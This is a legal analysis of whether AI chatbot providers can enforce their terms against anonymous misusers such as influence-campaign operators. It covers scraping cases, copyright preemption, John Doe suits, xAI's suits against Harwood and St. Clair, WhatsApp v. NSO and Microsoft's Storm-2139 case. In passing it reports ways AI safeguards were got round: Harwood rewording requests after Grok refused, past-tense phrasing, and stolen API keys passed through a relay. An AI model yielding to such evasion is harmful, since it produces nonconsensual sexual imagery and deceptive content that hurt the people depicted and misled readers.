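The terms governed "your use" of Meta's products. Meta argued that anyone who visits Facebook uses it, because each visit sends a request to Meta's servers. Chen read "use" more narrowly. Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection* reports that he thought the rules were meant to stop account holders from abusing the access their accounts give them. A company that collects only what everybody can see isn't using that access, so it is in the same position as any other visitor. Farella Braun + Martel represents scraping companies and welcomed the result, but its account of the decision matches the others.

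Chen also noted that Meta showed people its terms only when they registered, according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge rules against Meta in data scraping case*. Someone who never registered had no chance to read the terms, let alone agree to them.

Meta's removal of an earlier clause also counted against it. The 2009 version of Facebook's terms bound anyone who used the site, "whether or not you are a registered member of Facebook". Chen inferred from the removal that Meta knew how to write terms covering logged-out visitors and had decided not to.

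Meta's first fallback argument was that Bright Data had been a user for the part of the period when it held accounts. Chen replied that Bright Data had apparently kept those accounts for marketing, and that its logged-out scraping had nothing to do with them. Meta also relied on a clause that extended the ban on scraping beyond the end of the contract. Chen wouldn't enforce a promise with no end date, since courts are reluctant to read unclear wording as binding someone for life.

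### How far the ruling reaches chatbots

A chatbot provider can avoid much of what went wrong for Meta. Meta's terms were out of sight until people registered, while ChatGPT and Grok link to theirs on the page where visitors type. It would also be hard to argue that someone who sends a prompt isn't using the service. The tram opponent has the chatbot write fifty new comments, whereas someone who reads a public Facebook post only views what Meta already shows everyone.

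The provider can also include the clause that Meta dropped. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the October version of Grok's terms under xAI's new name, is written to form an agreement when people accept the terms or "otherwise access, interact with, and/or use the platform", which plainly includes people without accounts. This wording settles whom the terms cover, which was the issue in *Bright Data*. It doesn't settle whether anyone noticed the terms, which was the issue in *Skaggs*, because the clause can't give notice to people who never see the page it is on.

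Timing is also a problem, because the tram opponent posts the comments over the week after the chat. If the contract lasts only as long as the visit, the rule against passing off AI text as human writing might have lapsed by then. Chen objected to a ban with no limits, but he accepted that a promise can outlast a contract when the later conduct is closely connected to it. Posting the chatbot's text seems closely connected. To be safer, a provider could say that its rules on output apply for as long as someone uses the output, and could give clear notice before changing them, which would also help with the problem in *Trimble*.

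McCarthy explains that before *Bright Data*, scrapers who knew a site's terms and ignored them had historically lost, whether or not they logged in. Chen himself had ruled for LinkedIn on its contract claims against another data company, hiQ. McCarthy therefore wondered whether Meta could rewrite its terms, send a new warning and try again. Other judges don't have to follow *Bright Data*, because a trial court decided it.

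Still, Henderson and Lemley conclude from the case that a company's right to refuse service doesn't entitle it to impose any condition it likes on those it does serve. They think this is especially true when the company offers the service to everybody without a login or a fee. A rule against deceiving voters is a much more reasonable condition than a ban on copying public posts, so a court might well enforce it. But free and open access weakens the provider's position.

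### What an account adds

Meta's 2023 lawsuit against Voyager Labs, a surveillance company, had a stronger basis because Meta accused the company of scraping Facebook through tens of thousands of fake accounts. Someone who opens an account under a false name still goes through the registration page, which presents the terms. A provider therefore has 29 chances to obtain agreement from a campaign operator with 29 accounts, but can rely only on whatever the chat page says if the operator never logs in.

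Even when a user has an account, it can be unclear whether they agreed to later changes in the terms. X, Musk's social network, told its users about new terms in a pop-up window with a button marked "Got it". In 2026 that button became a point of dispute in a lawsuit by four people who say that Grok made sexualised images of them without their consent. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI wanted to move the case to Texas and said that the three plaintiffs who used X had each clicked "Got it" twice and kept using their accounts.

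The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and hadn't said which plaintiff saw which screen. One of the three plaintiffs had joined in March 2009, when the terms contained no provision on accepting future changes. The judge refused xAI's request to move or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but that doesn't establish what he thought of the button.

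In mid-October, a New York court accepted a click on the same "Got it" button as agreement to X's new terms. A man named Chen had sued X for closing his account, and the court sent his case to Texas. It held that the pop-up had reasonably informed him of the new terms, and he didn't deny clicking. Goldman is doubtful, since nothing in the pop-up told people that "Got it" meant "I agree". Chen had no lawyer, and Goldman suspects a good one might have argued this point more effectively.

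X has, however, won many such cases. In *Skaggs*, xAI cited five earlier decisions that had enforced its own or X's terms. In one, X had displayed a banner for a month and newspapers had covered the change. In another, *Taddeo-Waite v. X*, the links to the terms were blue and appeared between the buttons that people had to press. But X faced little opposition in some of the cases it won. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Twitter’s TOS Formation Upheld* (2025) notes that X gave the court in *Taddeo-Waite* what looks like a carefully cropped picture of the page, and that the user had no lawyer to object. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California moved the case to Texas after the user failed to respond.

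The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers that writes influential summaries of US law, published one on consumer contracts in 2024. As Henderson and Lemley read it, visiting a site is enough to accept whatever terms its owner has set. They call this "rather extreme" and say that courts haven't gone that far. Lemley has argued elsewhere that even the current rules allow something that is hardly a contract in the traditional sense. There is a practical case for leniency toward site owners, because a website with millions of visitors can't negotiate with each of them, and people who use a free service can reasonably expect it to have rules.

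X's victories concerned people with accounts, which is their main limitation when applied to logged-out visitors. A court has more evidence of agreement when somebody signed up years ago and has posted ever since than when somebody visited once anonymously. These disputes were also about where to hold a lawsuit, and a judge might be more sceptical of a company seeking money for a breach of its usage rules. But the test for whether a contract exists is the same in both kinds of case, so a provider whose notice fails can't rely on any of its terms.

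### Does copyright law override rules on misuse?

Even if a court finds that the tram opponent agreed to the terms, the opponent could argue that federal copyright law *preempts* the provider's claim, meaning that it overrides the state contract law on which the claim depends. Under this argument, Congress decided which uses of a text its owner may control, and companies shouldn't be able to create similar rights for themselves by posting terms on a website.

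The argument has some force because AI companies don't own what their models write. The US Copyright Office refuses to register text produced by a machine without human authorship, and several providers assign the user any rights that do exist. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a provider can't sue for copyright infringement when somebody misuses such text. It would have to rely on its contract, and courts disagree about when such a claim can succeed.

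Many courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision that held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only those who agreed to it. In these courts, copyright law hardly ever defeats a contract claim. The appeals court for New York is stricter about such claims. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and in 2022 the court rejected the claim because it was in effect an attempt to control copying.

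In 2024, a California judge reached a similar result by different reasoning in X's lawsuit against Bright Data over scraping, which was separate from Meta's. Judge William Alsup held that X's terms conflicted with the purposes of the Copyright Act because they would create a private copyright system over posts that belonged to X's users. He was particularly troubled that X had imposed its terms on hundreds of millions of people who had no chance to negotiate.

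Henderson and Lemley apply these cases to a scenario in which a group in the United States uses ChatGPT for a disinformation campaign, without logging in and behind VPNs. The group pastes in social media posts and posts the model's replies in answer to real people. The press blames OpenAI, which finds the leaders and sues them for breach of contract.

The argument for preemption is that the group was copying and displaying text, which is what copyright law governs, and OpenAI has no claim to own the text. The argument against it is that OpenAI's rule concerns the purpose of displaying the text. Henderson and Lemley compare this to a case in which the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers to advertise its clothes. The surfers could sue despite copyright law because the company had also named them, built an advertising campaign around them and sold the shirts they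 were wearing. OpenAI could similarly say that it objects to the harm the group's campaign does to it, not to the copying.

They tentatively conclude that courts are more likely to enforce rules on responsible use than rules against competition, such as a ban on training a rival model on ChatGPT's answers. Courts may see good public reasons to stop people from deceiving voters. But if other judges adopt Alsup's approach, even these rules could face a strong challenge.

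OpenAI's ban on presenting output as human-written should be among the safest terms, because it targets lying to readers, which copyright law hardly addresses. A general ban on political use would be more vulnerable, since it restricts where people may publish a text even if they deceive no one. For the tram comments, a provider would do best to rely on the rule against deception. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no provider had asked a court for money or an order against someone who broke such terms. xAI has since sued a Grok user, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), but that case is about sexual images.

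### People who only receive the text

A contract binds only the people who made it. If the tram opponent sends the fifty comments to five friends, who post ten each, the friends have promised the provider nothing. The terms also don't pass to the friends along with the text. Henderson and Lemley explain that courts have sometimes enforced conditions against later owners of a physical object or a copy of a program, but a provider that disclaims ownership of its output has no property to attach such conditions to.

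The provider might still have a claim against the opponent for working with others to break the rules, depending on what the terms forbid and what the opponent knew. Providers generally let people share output, so handing over the comments wouldn't by itself be a breach. In a larger operation, one person may write the prompts while others run the false personas, and the only one with a contract may be a junior employee.

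Relays and other deployers put another company between the visitor and the model's maker. Someone who reaches a model through Duck.ai sees DuckDuckGo's terms, so any agreement is with DuckDuckGo. The companies that made the models have contracts with DuckDuckGo but usually not with the visitor. They could ask DuckDuckGo to enforce its rules, but they probably couldn't sue the visitor under a contract they aren't party to, unless its terms gave them that right.

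### The same terms in Europe

European consumer law focuses more on whether a term is fair than on the colour of a link. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides, contrary to good faith. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies nearly the same test. Both list examples of terms that may be unfair, including those that irrevocably bind people to conditions they had no real chance to read beforehand. A faint notice at the bottom of a chat page is open to that objection.

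A ban on deceiving the public would probably pass the fairness test, because it takes nothing from consumers that the law has reason to protect. A clause requiring a Belgian visitor to resolve disputes in a Texas court probably wouldn't pass. SpaceXSI has separate terms for Europe and applies its Texas clause only in countries whose law allows it.

These protections cover consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. The tram opponent, as a private citizen with a grievance, may well qualify. A marketing company that runs influence operations for clients would not, so it would have less protection against the provider's terms.

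## Is a breach-of-contract suit a useful remedy against a campaign operator?

A breach-of-contract suit is rarely useful against an anonymous campaign operator. Even if an American court accepted the provider's terms as a valid contract, the provider would probably spend far more on the suit than it could recover. A suit can work against a company that the provider can name and that has money within a court's reach. No AI provider appears to have sued over an influence operation.

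### Suing a person whose name is unknown

American courts let a plaintiff sue an unknown person under a placeholder name, usually John Doe. The main purpose of a *John Doe suit* is to obtain subpoenas, which order someone outside the case to hand over records. In federal court, the two sides normally can't demand evidence until they have met to plan the case. That is impossible when the defendant is unknown, so the plaintiff has to ask the judge for permission to seek evidence early. Judges generally want to see that a real person is behind the conduct, that the plaintiff has tried other ways to find them, and that the claim isn't hopeless.

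Most plaintiffs start by asking a website for the IP address behind a post. The provider in the tram example already has the address from which the opponent requested the fifty comments, so it can skip that step and ask the internet company that owns the address which customer was using it at the time. It could also ask the local newspaper for the commenters' email addresses, though newspapers often fight such requests.

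The internet company usually warns its customer before disclosing their name, and federal law requires cable companies to do so. The customer can then object through a lawyer without giving a name. If the judge rejects the objection, or nobody objects, the company names the customer, and the AI provider can replace "John Doe" with that name in the lawsuit.

A suit based only on a contract might have to start in a state court. Federal courts hear such claims only when the two sides come from different states or countries and more than $75,000 is at stake. The provider doesn't know where John Doe lives, and its losses from fifty comments about a tram are almost certainly below $75,000.

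### The tests that protect anonymous speakers

*Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey case, is one of two state rulings that set the best-known limits on unmasking anonymous speakers. Dendrite, a software company, wanted the name of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The appeals court said that a plaintiff must try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for every element of its claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case and the need for the name against the speaker's right to anonymity. Dendrite didn't get the name because it hadn't shown that the posts had harmed it.

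In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman in Delaware and his wife wanted to know who had insulted him on a local blog. The state's supreme court kept the requirements of notice and evidence but dropped the separate weighing. It required plaintiffs to have enough evidence to reach a trial on every element they could prove without knowing the speaker's name. The couple failed because no reasonable reader would have taken the insults as statements of fact. The court also worried that some plaintiffs sue mainly to expose their critics.

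Both cases concerned defamation. Courts have often applied a less strict test when someone shared copyrighted music or when the speech was commercial. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit suggested that the strictness of the test should depend on the kind of speech, with the most protection for political speech.

The tram comments are political speech, even if the commenters are invented. The provider would reply that it objects to the fifty false identities, not the opinion. That is a good argument, but under either test the provider would still need evidence for its claim, and harm is the hardest part to prove.

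Suing a local resident over a public issue carries another risk. Many states have laws against lawsuits that punish people for speaking out. California's lets a defendant ask the judge to dismiss such a claim early, and a plaintiff who loses at that stage usually has to pay the defendant's legal fees. The judge might deny the request because of the tram opponent's deception, but the provider would first have to contest it in court.

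### When the trail ends at a relay or the wrong house

A subpoena can only obtain records that exist. If the tram opponent had used Duck.ai, the model's maker would have seen only DuckDuckGo's IP address, and DuckDuckGo says it can't tell which user sent a prompt. A VPN company that keeps no logs would have nothing to hand over either. Internet providers also delete their records of which customer had which IP address, and no general US law requires them to keep those records.

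When hundreds of households share one public IP address, the internet company needs the exact time and the port number, which distinguishes connections on the same address, to identify the customer. An AI provider that hasn't logged the port may get back a list of customers or nothing.

A subpoena can also identify an innocent person. If a campaign operator routed traffic through a rented household connection, the subpoena would identify the family whose television box carried it. Even without a proxy, the internet customer may not be the person who typed the prompt. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the Ninth Circuit rejected a film company's copyright claim against a man who ran an adult foster care home, because being the registered internet customer didn't show that he had downloaded the film.

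John Doe suits therefore work best against people like the tram opponent, who used a home connection and took no precautions. A professional campaign operator who hides every connection is much harder to identify, though their campaign may do far more damage.

### Serving papers and establishing jurisdiction

Once the provider has a name, it must formally deliver the lawsuit to the defendant. This is easy if the defendant lives in the same town. If the defendant is abroad, a government office in that country usually delivers the papers under a treaty. That can take many months in China, and Russia has refused to process American requests in civil cases since 2003.

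A judge can approve other ways to serve a defendant. In 2016 a federal judge in California let a nonprofit serve a Kuwaiti man through Twitter. A provider might ask to serve an operator through the campaign's fake accounts, the one place it knows the operator will look. If a properly served defendant doesn't answer, the court can enter a default judgment.

The court also needs *jurisdiction*, meaning authority over the defendant. Terms of use can help, because a user who accepts a clause sending disputes to a particular court usually agrees to be sued there. xAI's 2025 terms named the courts of Tarrant County, Texas, according to PPC Land. A defendant who never accepted the terms isn't bound by that clause, so the provider would have to show some other connection between the misuse and the place where it sued.

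Even if the provider wins a default judgment, it still has to collect. It can seize money or property the defendant has in the United States. Otherwise it must ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and a Russian or Chinese court is unlikely to help an American company collect from a campaign that served the court's own government.

### Campaign operators who work for a state

A foreign government and its agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. An exception covers commercial activity, which the law defines by what the government did rather than why. Anyone can use a chatbot, so a provider might persuade a judge that the use was commercial even if the government's purpose was to discredit a foreign politician. No court seems to have decided this.

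Even if the provider wins that argument, it might not collect any money, because the law also protects most of a foreign state's property from seizure. Suing the individual official might not avoid the problem, because officials can have immunity for what they do on a government's behalf.

Private contractors are easier to sue than governments. The Israeli spyware company NSO Group argued that it should share the immunity of the governments it worked for, but the Ninth Circuit rejected this in 2021. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. If OpenAI could name that company, it could probably rebut an immunity claim, but it would still have to collect any damages from a business in China.

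### Proving breach and proving loss

A civil court only has to find it more likely than not that the defendant broke the contract. To prove a breach of the rule against passing off AI text as human writing, the provider would have to show that its model wrote the comments, that the defendant requested them, and that the defendant posted them under false names or arranged for others to do so. If twenty posts under twenty names all match one stored reply, the provider has most of the proof it needs. A provider that has deleted its replies may have to rely on a confession or on files from the defendant's computer.

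Loss is harder to prove. Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the injured side where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. They cover only the injured side's own foreseeable losses, which it must prove with reasonable certainty. Courts don't normally add *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant beyond the harm done, for breach of contract alone.

At a dollar per million tokens, the fifty tram comments cost the provider less than a third of a cent to generate. Two days of an investigator's time might add about $1,000. The provider could also claim damage to its reputation, but it would have to separate that damage from the effects of everything else people say about AI companies, including criticism of its own safeguards.

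Most of the harm falls on people other than the provider. Residents are misled about what their neighbours think, and the town may lose a tram line it would otherwise have approved. A councillor whom the comments falsely accuse of taking bribes could sue for defamation, but the provider can't collect damages on the councillor's behalf. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to define and restrict harmful uses of AI by statute, rather than leave this to companies' private terms, though they concede that this gives model makers fewer tools. A statute would at least fit the harm better, since it can set a penalty for deceiving the public or let the people harmed bring the case.

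### Setting the damages in advance

A provider could try to avoid the problem with a *liquidated damages* clause, which fixes the sum for a breach in advance. X's 2024 terms did this for scraping, at $15,000 for every million posts that someone accessed in a day. A chatbot's terms might charge $100 for each comment that a user passes off as human. The tram opponent would owe $5,000, and the operator of a 50,000-comment campaign would owe $5 million.

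American courts enforce clauses that set damages in advance when the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to calculate, but not when it is a penalty. The difficulty of measuring a provider's loss would favour enforcement. But the provider would have to explain how it arrived at $100 per comment, and investigating 50,000 comments doesn't cost 50,000 times as much as investigating one. Under EU consumer law, a term that makes consumers pay disproportionately high compensation may also be unfair.

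The UK Supreme Court has been more generous. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), it upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed by almost an hour in a free car park. The company hadn't lost £85, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces, and the charge wasn't out of proportion to that interest. A free chatbot is similar in some ways, since its provider also has an interest in how people use something they haven't paid for. But the car park displayed the charge on large, prominent signs, which gave much clearer notice than a faint line at the bottom of a chat page.

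### xAI v. Harwood

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina, for using Grok to make sexualised images of real adults and children. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) says the case is "understood to be the first" that an AI company has brought against a user over what its own system produced. The nearest earlier example in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) is a 2024 suit by Microsoft, but Microsoft accused its defendants of stealing access keys, and nobody has suggested that Harwood hacked Grok.

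In its complaint, xAI alleges that Harwood opened two accounts under false identities and used them between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He allegedly uploaded ordinary photographs and asked Grok to sexualise the people in them. xAI says Grok refused on "numerous occasions" and that he kept rewording his requests to get around its safeguards.

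The false names didn't matter by the time xAI sued. Police had arrested Harwood in February, and South Carolina's attorney general had announced the arrest in March, so xAI already had a named defendant in the country. Harwood faces eight state charges of sexually exploiting minors.

xAI still has to prove its loss. It is seeking unspecified damages and an order permanently barring Harwood, the user it is suing, from Grok (Brittain, 2026, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*). It also wants the court to declare that he broke the terms (Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). The losses it alleges are "significant legal risk and reputational damage", both of which are hard to quantify.

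xAI relies heavily on an *indemnity clause*, under which users agree to cover the company's costs if their conduct leads someone else to sue it. If Harwood's victims sued xAI, he would have to pay its legal expenses. Mike Masnick, writing for Techdirt in July, found no sign that they had done so, which left it unclear what the clause would pay for. The same clause could help a provider against a campaign operator if, say, a smeared politician sued the provider. It would do nothing about harm to the public that leads to no lawsuit.

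xAI may also want the case for other reasons. It is a defendant in several countries, where people argue that the company is responsible for what Grok makes. Its complaint against Harwood calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", which puts the responsibility on the user. Masnick objects that Musk had joked about and promoted this kind of image, and that xAI's argument would let it sue over any breach of its terms, not just crimes. A ruling for xAI could be worth more in those other cases than anything Harwood could pay.

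The case is before Judge Reed O'Connor in the federal court for northern Texas. As of early December 2026, no ruling, settlement or reply from Harwood appears to be public. If Harwood doesn't contest the suit, a default judgment would be weak evidence of how such a claim would fare against a defendant who fights it.

The complaint also shows how rarely a provider sues. xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. Yet the Harwood suit is the only known one of its kind.

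### Has a provider sued over an influence operation?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have responded to the influence operations they described by banning accounts, sharing leads and publishing reports. None has announced a contract suit against the people responsible. Henderson and Lemley's example of OpenAI suing a disinformation group remains hypothetical.

In 2018 Facebook removed the page of the Federal Agency of News, a Russian outlet that it linked to the Internet Research Agency. The outlet sued Facebook for breach of contract, among other claims, and a California court dismissed the case. Facebook didn't need a court to remove the page, and a provider doesn't need one to close an account, so a lawsuit is worth the cost only if it achieves more than a ban would.

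### WhatsApp v. NSO

WhatsApp's case against NSO is the strongest precedent for a company suing someone who abused its service. NSO makes Pegasus, spyware that it sells to governments. In 2019 WhatsApp accused it of using a flaw in the app's calling feature to hack about 1,400 users. Computer Weekly's *Meta awarded $167m in court battle with spyware mercenaries* reports that Judge Phyllis Hamilton had evidence that Pegasus code passed through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times in one month. In late 2024 she found NSO liable for breaching WhatsApp's terms and breaking two computer-misuse laws.

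In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation, the full amount WhatsApp had requested, and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. These figures come from Davis Polk's *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, written by the law firm that represented WhatsApp. In October Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation:

- punitive damages: 9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471
- total: $4,002,471 + $444,719 = $4,447,190

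CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that the judge thought there had been too few cases about electronic surveillance in the smartphone era to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", as a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would require.

The punitive damages depended on more than the contract. If WhatsApp had sued only for breach of its terms, it could have expected no more than the $444,719, after about six years of litigation against a company that had hacked 1,400 people. A chatbot provider whose model wrote some misleading comments could probably prove only a much smaller loss.

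The more valuable result was an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something. Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. She reasoned that people would be less willing to use WhatsApp if its encryption didn't protect them, a harm that is hard to repair with money. NSO had told her that such an order could "force NSO Group out of business". The order doesn't cover NSO's government customers or Meta's other products.

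NSO has appealed, and Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, as Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reports. In August 2026 NSO was still contesting the contract claim, the injunction, the punitive damages and an award of WhatsApp's legal fees, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026). Eleven human rights, privacy and press freedom groups support WhatsApp in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), arguing that the injunction protects journalists and activists, and that without it NSO would go on enabling human rights violations.

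An injunction would add the risk of fines or even jail for a campaign operator too, whereas one who comes back after a ban just loses another account. That risk matters to a company with offices and staff in a country that will enforce the order, but much less to a person the provider can't recognise, because nobody could prove that they had come back.

NSO also needed WhatsApp in particular because its targets used it, whereas a campaign operator barred from ChatGPT can write the same comments with another chatbot. The provider could ask for a wider order against posting deceptive comments anywhere, but American judges are very reluctant to forbid speech in advance. An order not to use one company's service is much easier to justify.

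### xAI v. St. Clair

A provider can also use its terms against someone who complains about its model. Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026, alleging that Grok had produced sexually explicit images of her without her consent.

xAI sued her in Texas. It argues that she broke its terms of service by bringing her case in New York, because the terms send disputes to Texas. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026) lists it as a contract case before O'Connor, the same judge who has the Harwood case. In April St. Clair asked him to dismiss it as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Curley (2026), in *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*. xAI asked him in August to keep the suit alive, as reported in Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. No decision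 on her request seems to have become public.

Companies routinely choose a court in advance, and one with millions of users has good reason to avoid lawsuits in every state. But St. Clair is suing over what Grok did to her, not over a service she bought. According to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, xAI updated the terms the day after she contacted the company. More generally, if sending Grok a message counts as accepting its terms, people who ask it to remove an image of themselves may have agreed to sue in Texas.

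A contract that makes it easy to sue campaign operators would also give a provider power over its critics. A researcher who has a chatbot invent fifty fake residents, to show that it will, might break the same rule as the tram opponent. The provider could promise in its terms not to sue over good-faith research or complaints, and it would lose little by doing so.

### What a suit is worth in money

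Suppose a provider considers suing an anonymous campaign operator. It thinks it has a 10% chance of identifying the operator, a 50% chance of then winning a judgment, and a 10% chance of collecting if it wins. It hopes for $1 million in damages. On average, the suit would bring in:

10% × 50% × 10% × $1,000,000 = $5,000

All these numbers are assumptions, and the $1 million is generous because it is more than twice WhatsApp's losses from hacking. The table shows how the answer changes if the provider already knows who the defendant is.

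| Defendant | Identified | Judgment | Collected | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous campaign operator | 10% | 50% | 10% | $5,000 |
| Named company in a country that won't enforce the judgment | 100% | 50% | 10% | $50,000 |
| Named company with assets within reach | 100% | 50% | 80% | $400,000 |

Suppose that trying to identify the operator costs $30,000 in legal fees and the rest of the case costs $300,000. The provider pays the larger sum only if it finds a name, which happens one time in ten. The average cost per attempt is $30,000 + 10% × $300,000 = $60,000, or twelve times the average recovery. Finding one operator takes ten searches on average, so suing one would cost the provider 10 × $30,000 + $300,000 = $600,000, including the failed searches.

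The provider would gain $100,000 on average by suing a named company with assets within reach, but that assumes it can prove a $1 million loss. At the same odds, it needs to prove a loss of at least $750,000 to break even, and the cost of a few investigators' time won't reach that. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers. A clause making the loser pay would help, but it would be little use against someone who never pays the judgment.

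### Evidence, court orders and deterrence

The sum leaves out the evidence a suit can produce. WhatsApp was able to question NSO's witnesses under oath, as EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* notes. NSO had argued that much of the evidence, including the Pegasus code, was state secrets it could not legally hand over. WhatsApp's lawyers at Davis Polk say they defeated that objection. A suit against a company that sells influence operations might similarly reveal its clients and its other campaigns.

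An anonymous operator who never appears in court will not hand over any information. Records subpoenaed from domain sellers, payment companies and social networks could still link websites and accounts that had seemed unrelated, even if the provider never learned the operator's name. But courts are wary of plaintiffs who sue only to gather information, as *Cahill* shows.

A defendant who fights the case can also seek evidence from the provider about how it detected the campaign, how often its detectors are wrong and what it knew about similar misuse. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024, saying that continuing could expose sensitive information about how it protects its users. If an AI provider had to explain its detection methods to one campaign operator, others could learn how to avoid them.

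A court order can sometimes take down a campaign's infrastructure, such as the domain names of its fake news sites. Losing those could harm the operation more than losing a chatbot. However, a contract claim is a poor basis for such an order, because the companies that sell and host the domains never agreed to the chatbot's terms. Claims under computer-misuse or trademark law are usually better.

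Deterrence is probably the best argument for suing at a loss. One well-known judgment might deter other operators, and most of that benefit would go to the public and to rival providers, so a company that considers only its own finances will sue too seldom. But an operator who does the same calculation would expect to lose only $5,000, less than 1% of the $600,000 annual budget in the largest Rybar proposal. An operator in Russia could ignore the case. Ordinary users with assets to lose would fear a lawsuit most, including some who had done nothing wrong.

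A lawsuit attracts more attention than a ban, and journalists can quote the court documents, but the publicity can also bring readers to a campaign that had almost none. Providers can already expose a campaign by publishing a report, as OpenAI did with Stop News, without serving papers or proving a loss.

The French advertising agency that used Claude for its fake local news sites would be a more promising defendant than most. It is a commercial business in a country with reliable courts, it needed an account, and a judgment could damage its standing with clients. But Anthropic says it banned the agency before the sites had attracted an audience, so even here a court might ask what Anthropic had lost.

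## Which other legal routes can a provider use?

A provider can sue under laws that need no contract, enforce its agreement with a deployer, or refer a campaign to a social network or the authorities. Most non-contract claims are suited to break-ins or theft, and using a page open to everyone requires neither. The provider has more power when the misuse comes through a deployer, because it knows who the deployer is and can end the deployer's access.

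### Claims that need no contract

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, also lets victims sue. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. For years, many courts treated using a website in a way its owner had forbidden as exceeding authorisation, so companies could use the Act to enforce their terms.

The Supreme Court ended that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). As Henderson and Lemley explain, people now exceed their access only if they enter a part of the computer that is closed to them. Misusing an open part isn't enough, and the tram opponent used only the public chat page.

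Some scholars argue that a model's refusals could count as a closed area, so talking the model out of one would be a kind of break-in. Henderson and Lemley consider this a stretch, because the user has only asked a question and the model has answered it. The act is also a criminal statute, so this reading could make it a crime to reword a refused request.

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a blocked visitor who returns to an open chat page probably isn't accessing it without authorisation. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that a company called Power Ventures had accessed Facebook without authorisation by carrying on after Facebook told it to stop, but that case involved data behind a login. In 2022, in LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, the same court said that access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to public websites. Most civil claims under the act also require a loss of at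 least $5,000 within a year, and two days of investigating the tram comments would cost about $1,000.

*Trespass to chattels* means interfering with someone's movable property, in this case the provider's servers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim over unwanted emails because they had distracted Intel's staff without damaging its computers. The harm from propaganda likewise comes from its effect on readers. A provider would have a stronger claim if automated traffic had slowed its service. In November 2024, a California judge let X pursue a trespass claim against Bright Data because X alleged that scraping had caused server failures. Fifty comments wouldn't cause such failures. Henderson and Lemley add that the law outside California is less clear.

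The Digital Millennium Copyright Act's anti-circumvention rules forbid breaking a digital lock that protects a copyrighted work. A provider might argue that its model's refusals are such a lock. Henderson and Lemley doubt this because the model's output generally has no copyright, and because people sometimes get past refusals by accident, for example by putting a request in the past tense. The US Copyright Office's position is also that getting around a model's safeguards isn't circumvention under this law.

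The argument could also backfire. If a provider claimed that refusals protect copyrighted works stored inside its model, it would be conceding that the model stores those works, which authors are trying to prove in court against AI companies.

A CAPTCHA more plausibly counts as a lock. In 2007 a California judge found that Ticketmaster would probably win its claim against a company whose software got past the CAPTCHA on Ticketmaster's site. A chatbot provider might make the same claim against someone who sells tools for automated access that get past its CAPTCHA, but not against a person who solves the puzzle.

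Henderson and Lemley expect copyright law to override most other state-law claims, such as unfair competition and unjust enrichment, when they are based on what someone does with a model's output. It can do so even though the output has no copyright, because Congress also meant to stop states from protecting material that it deliberately left outside copyright.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

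Microsoft has brought several of these claims against a group it calls Storm-2139. The group used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. Each customer has an API key, a 52-character code that its software sends with every request to identify the account.

In July 2024 Microsoft found people using stolen keys to make forbidden images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says the keys came from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Some members of the group built a simple program for requesting images and a relay that sent the requests to Microsoft using the stolen keys. Others sold access. The users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

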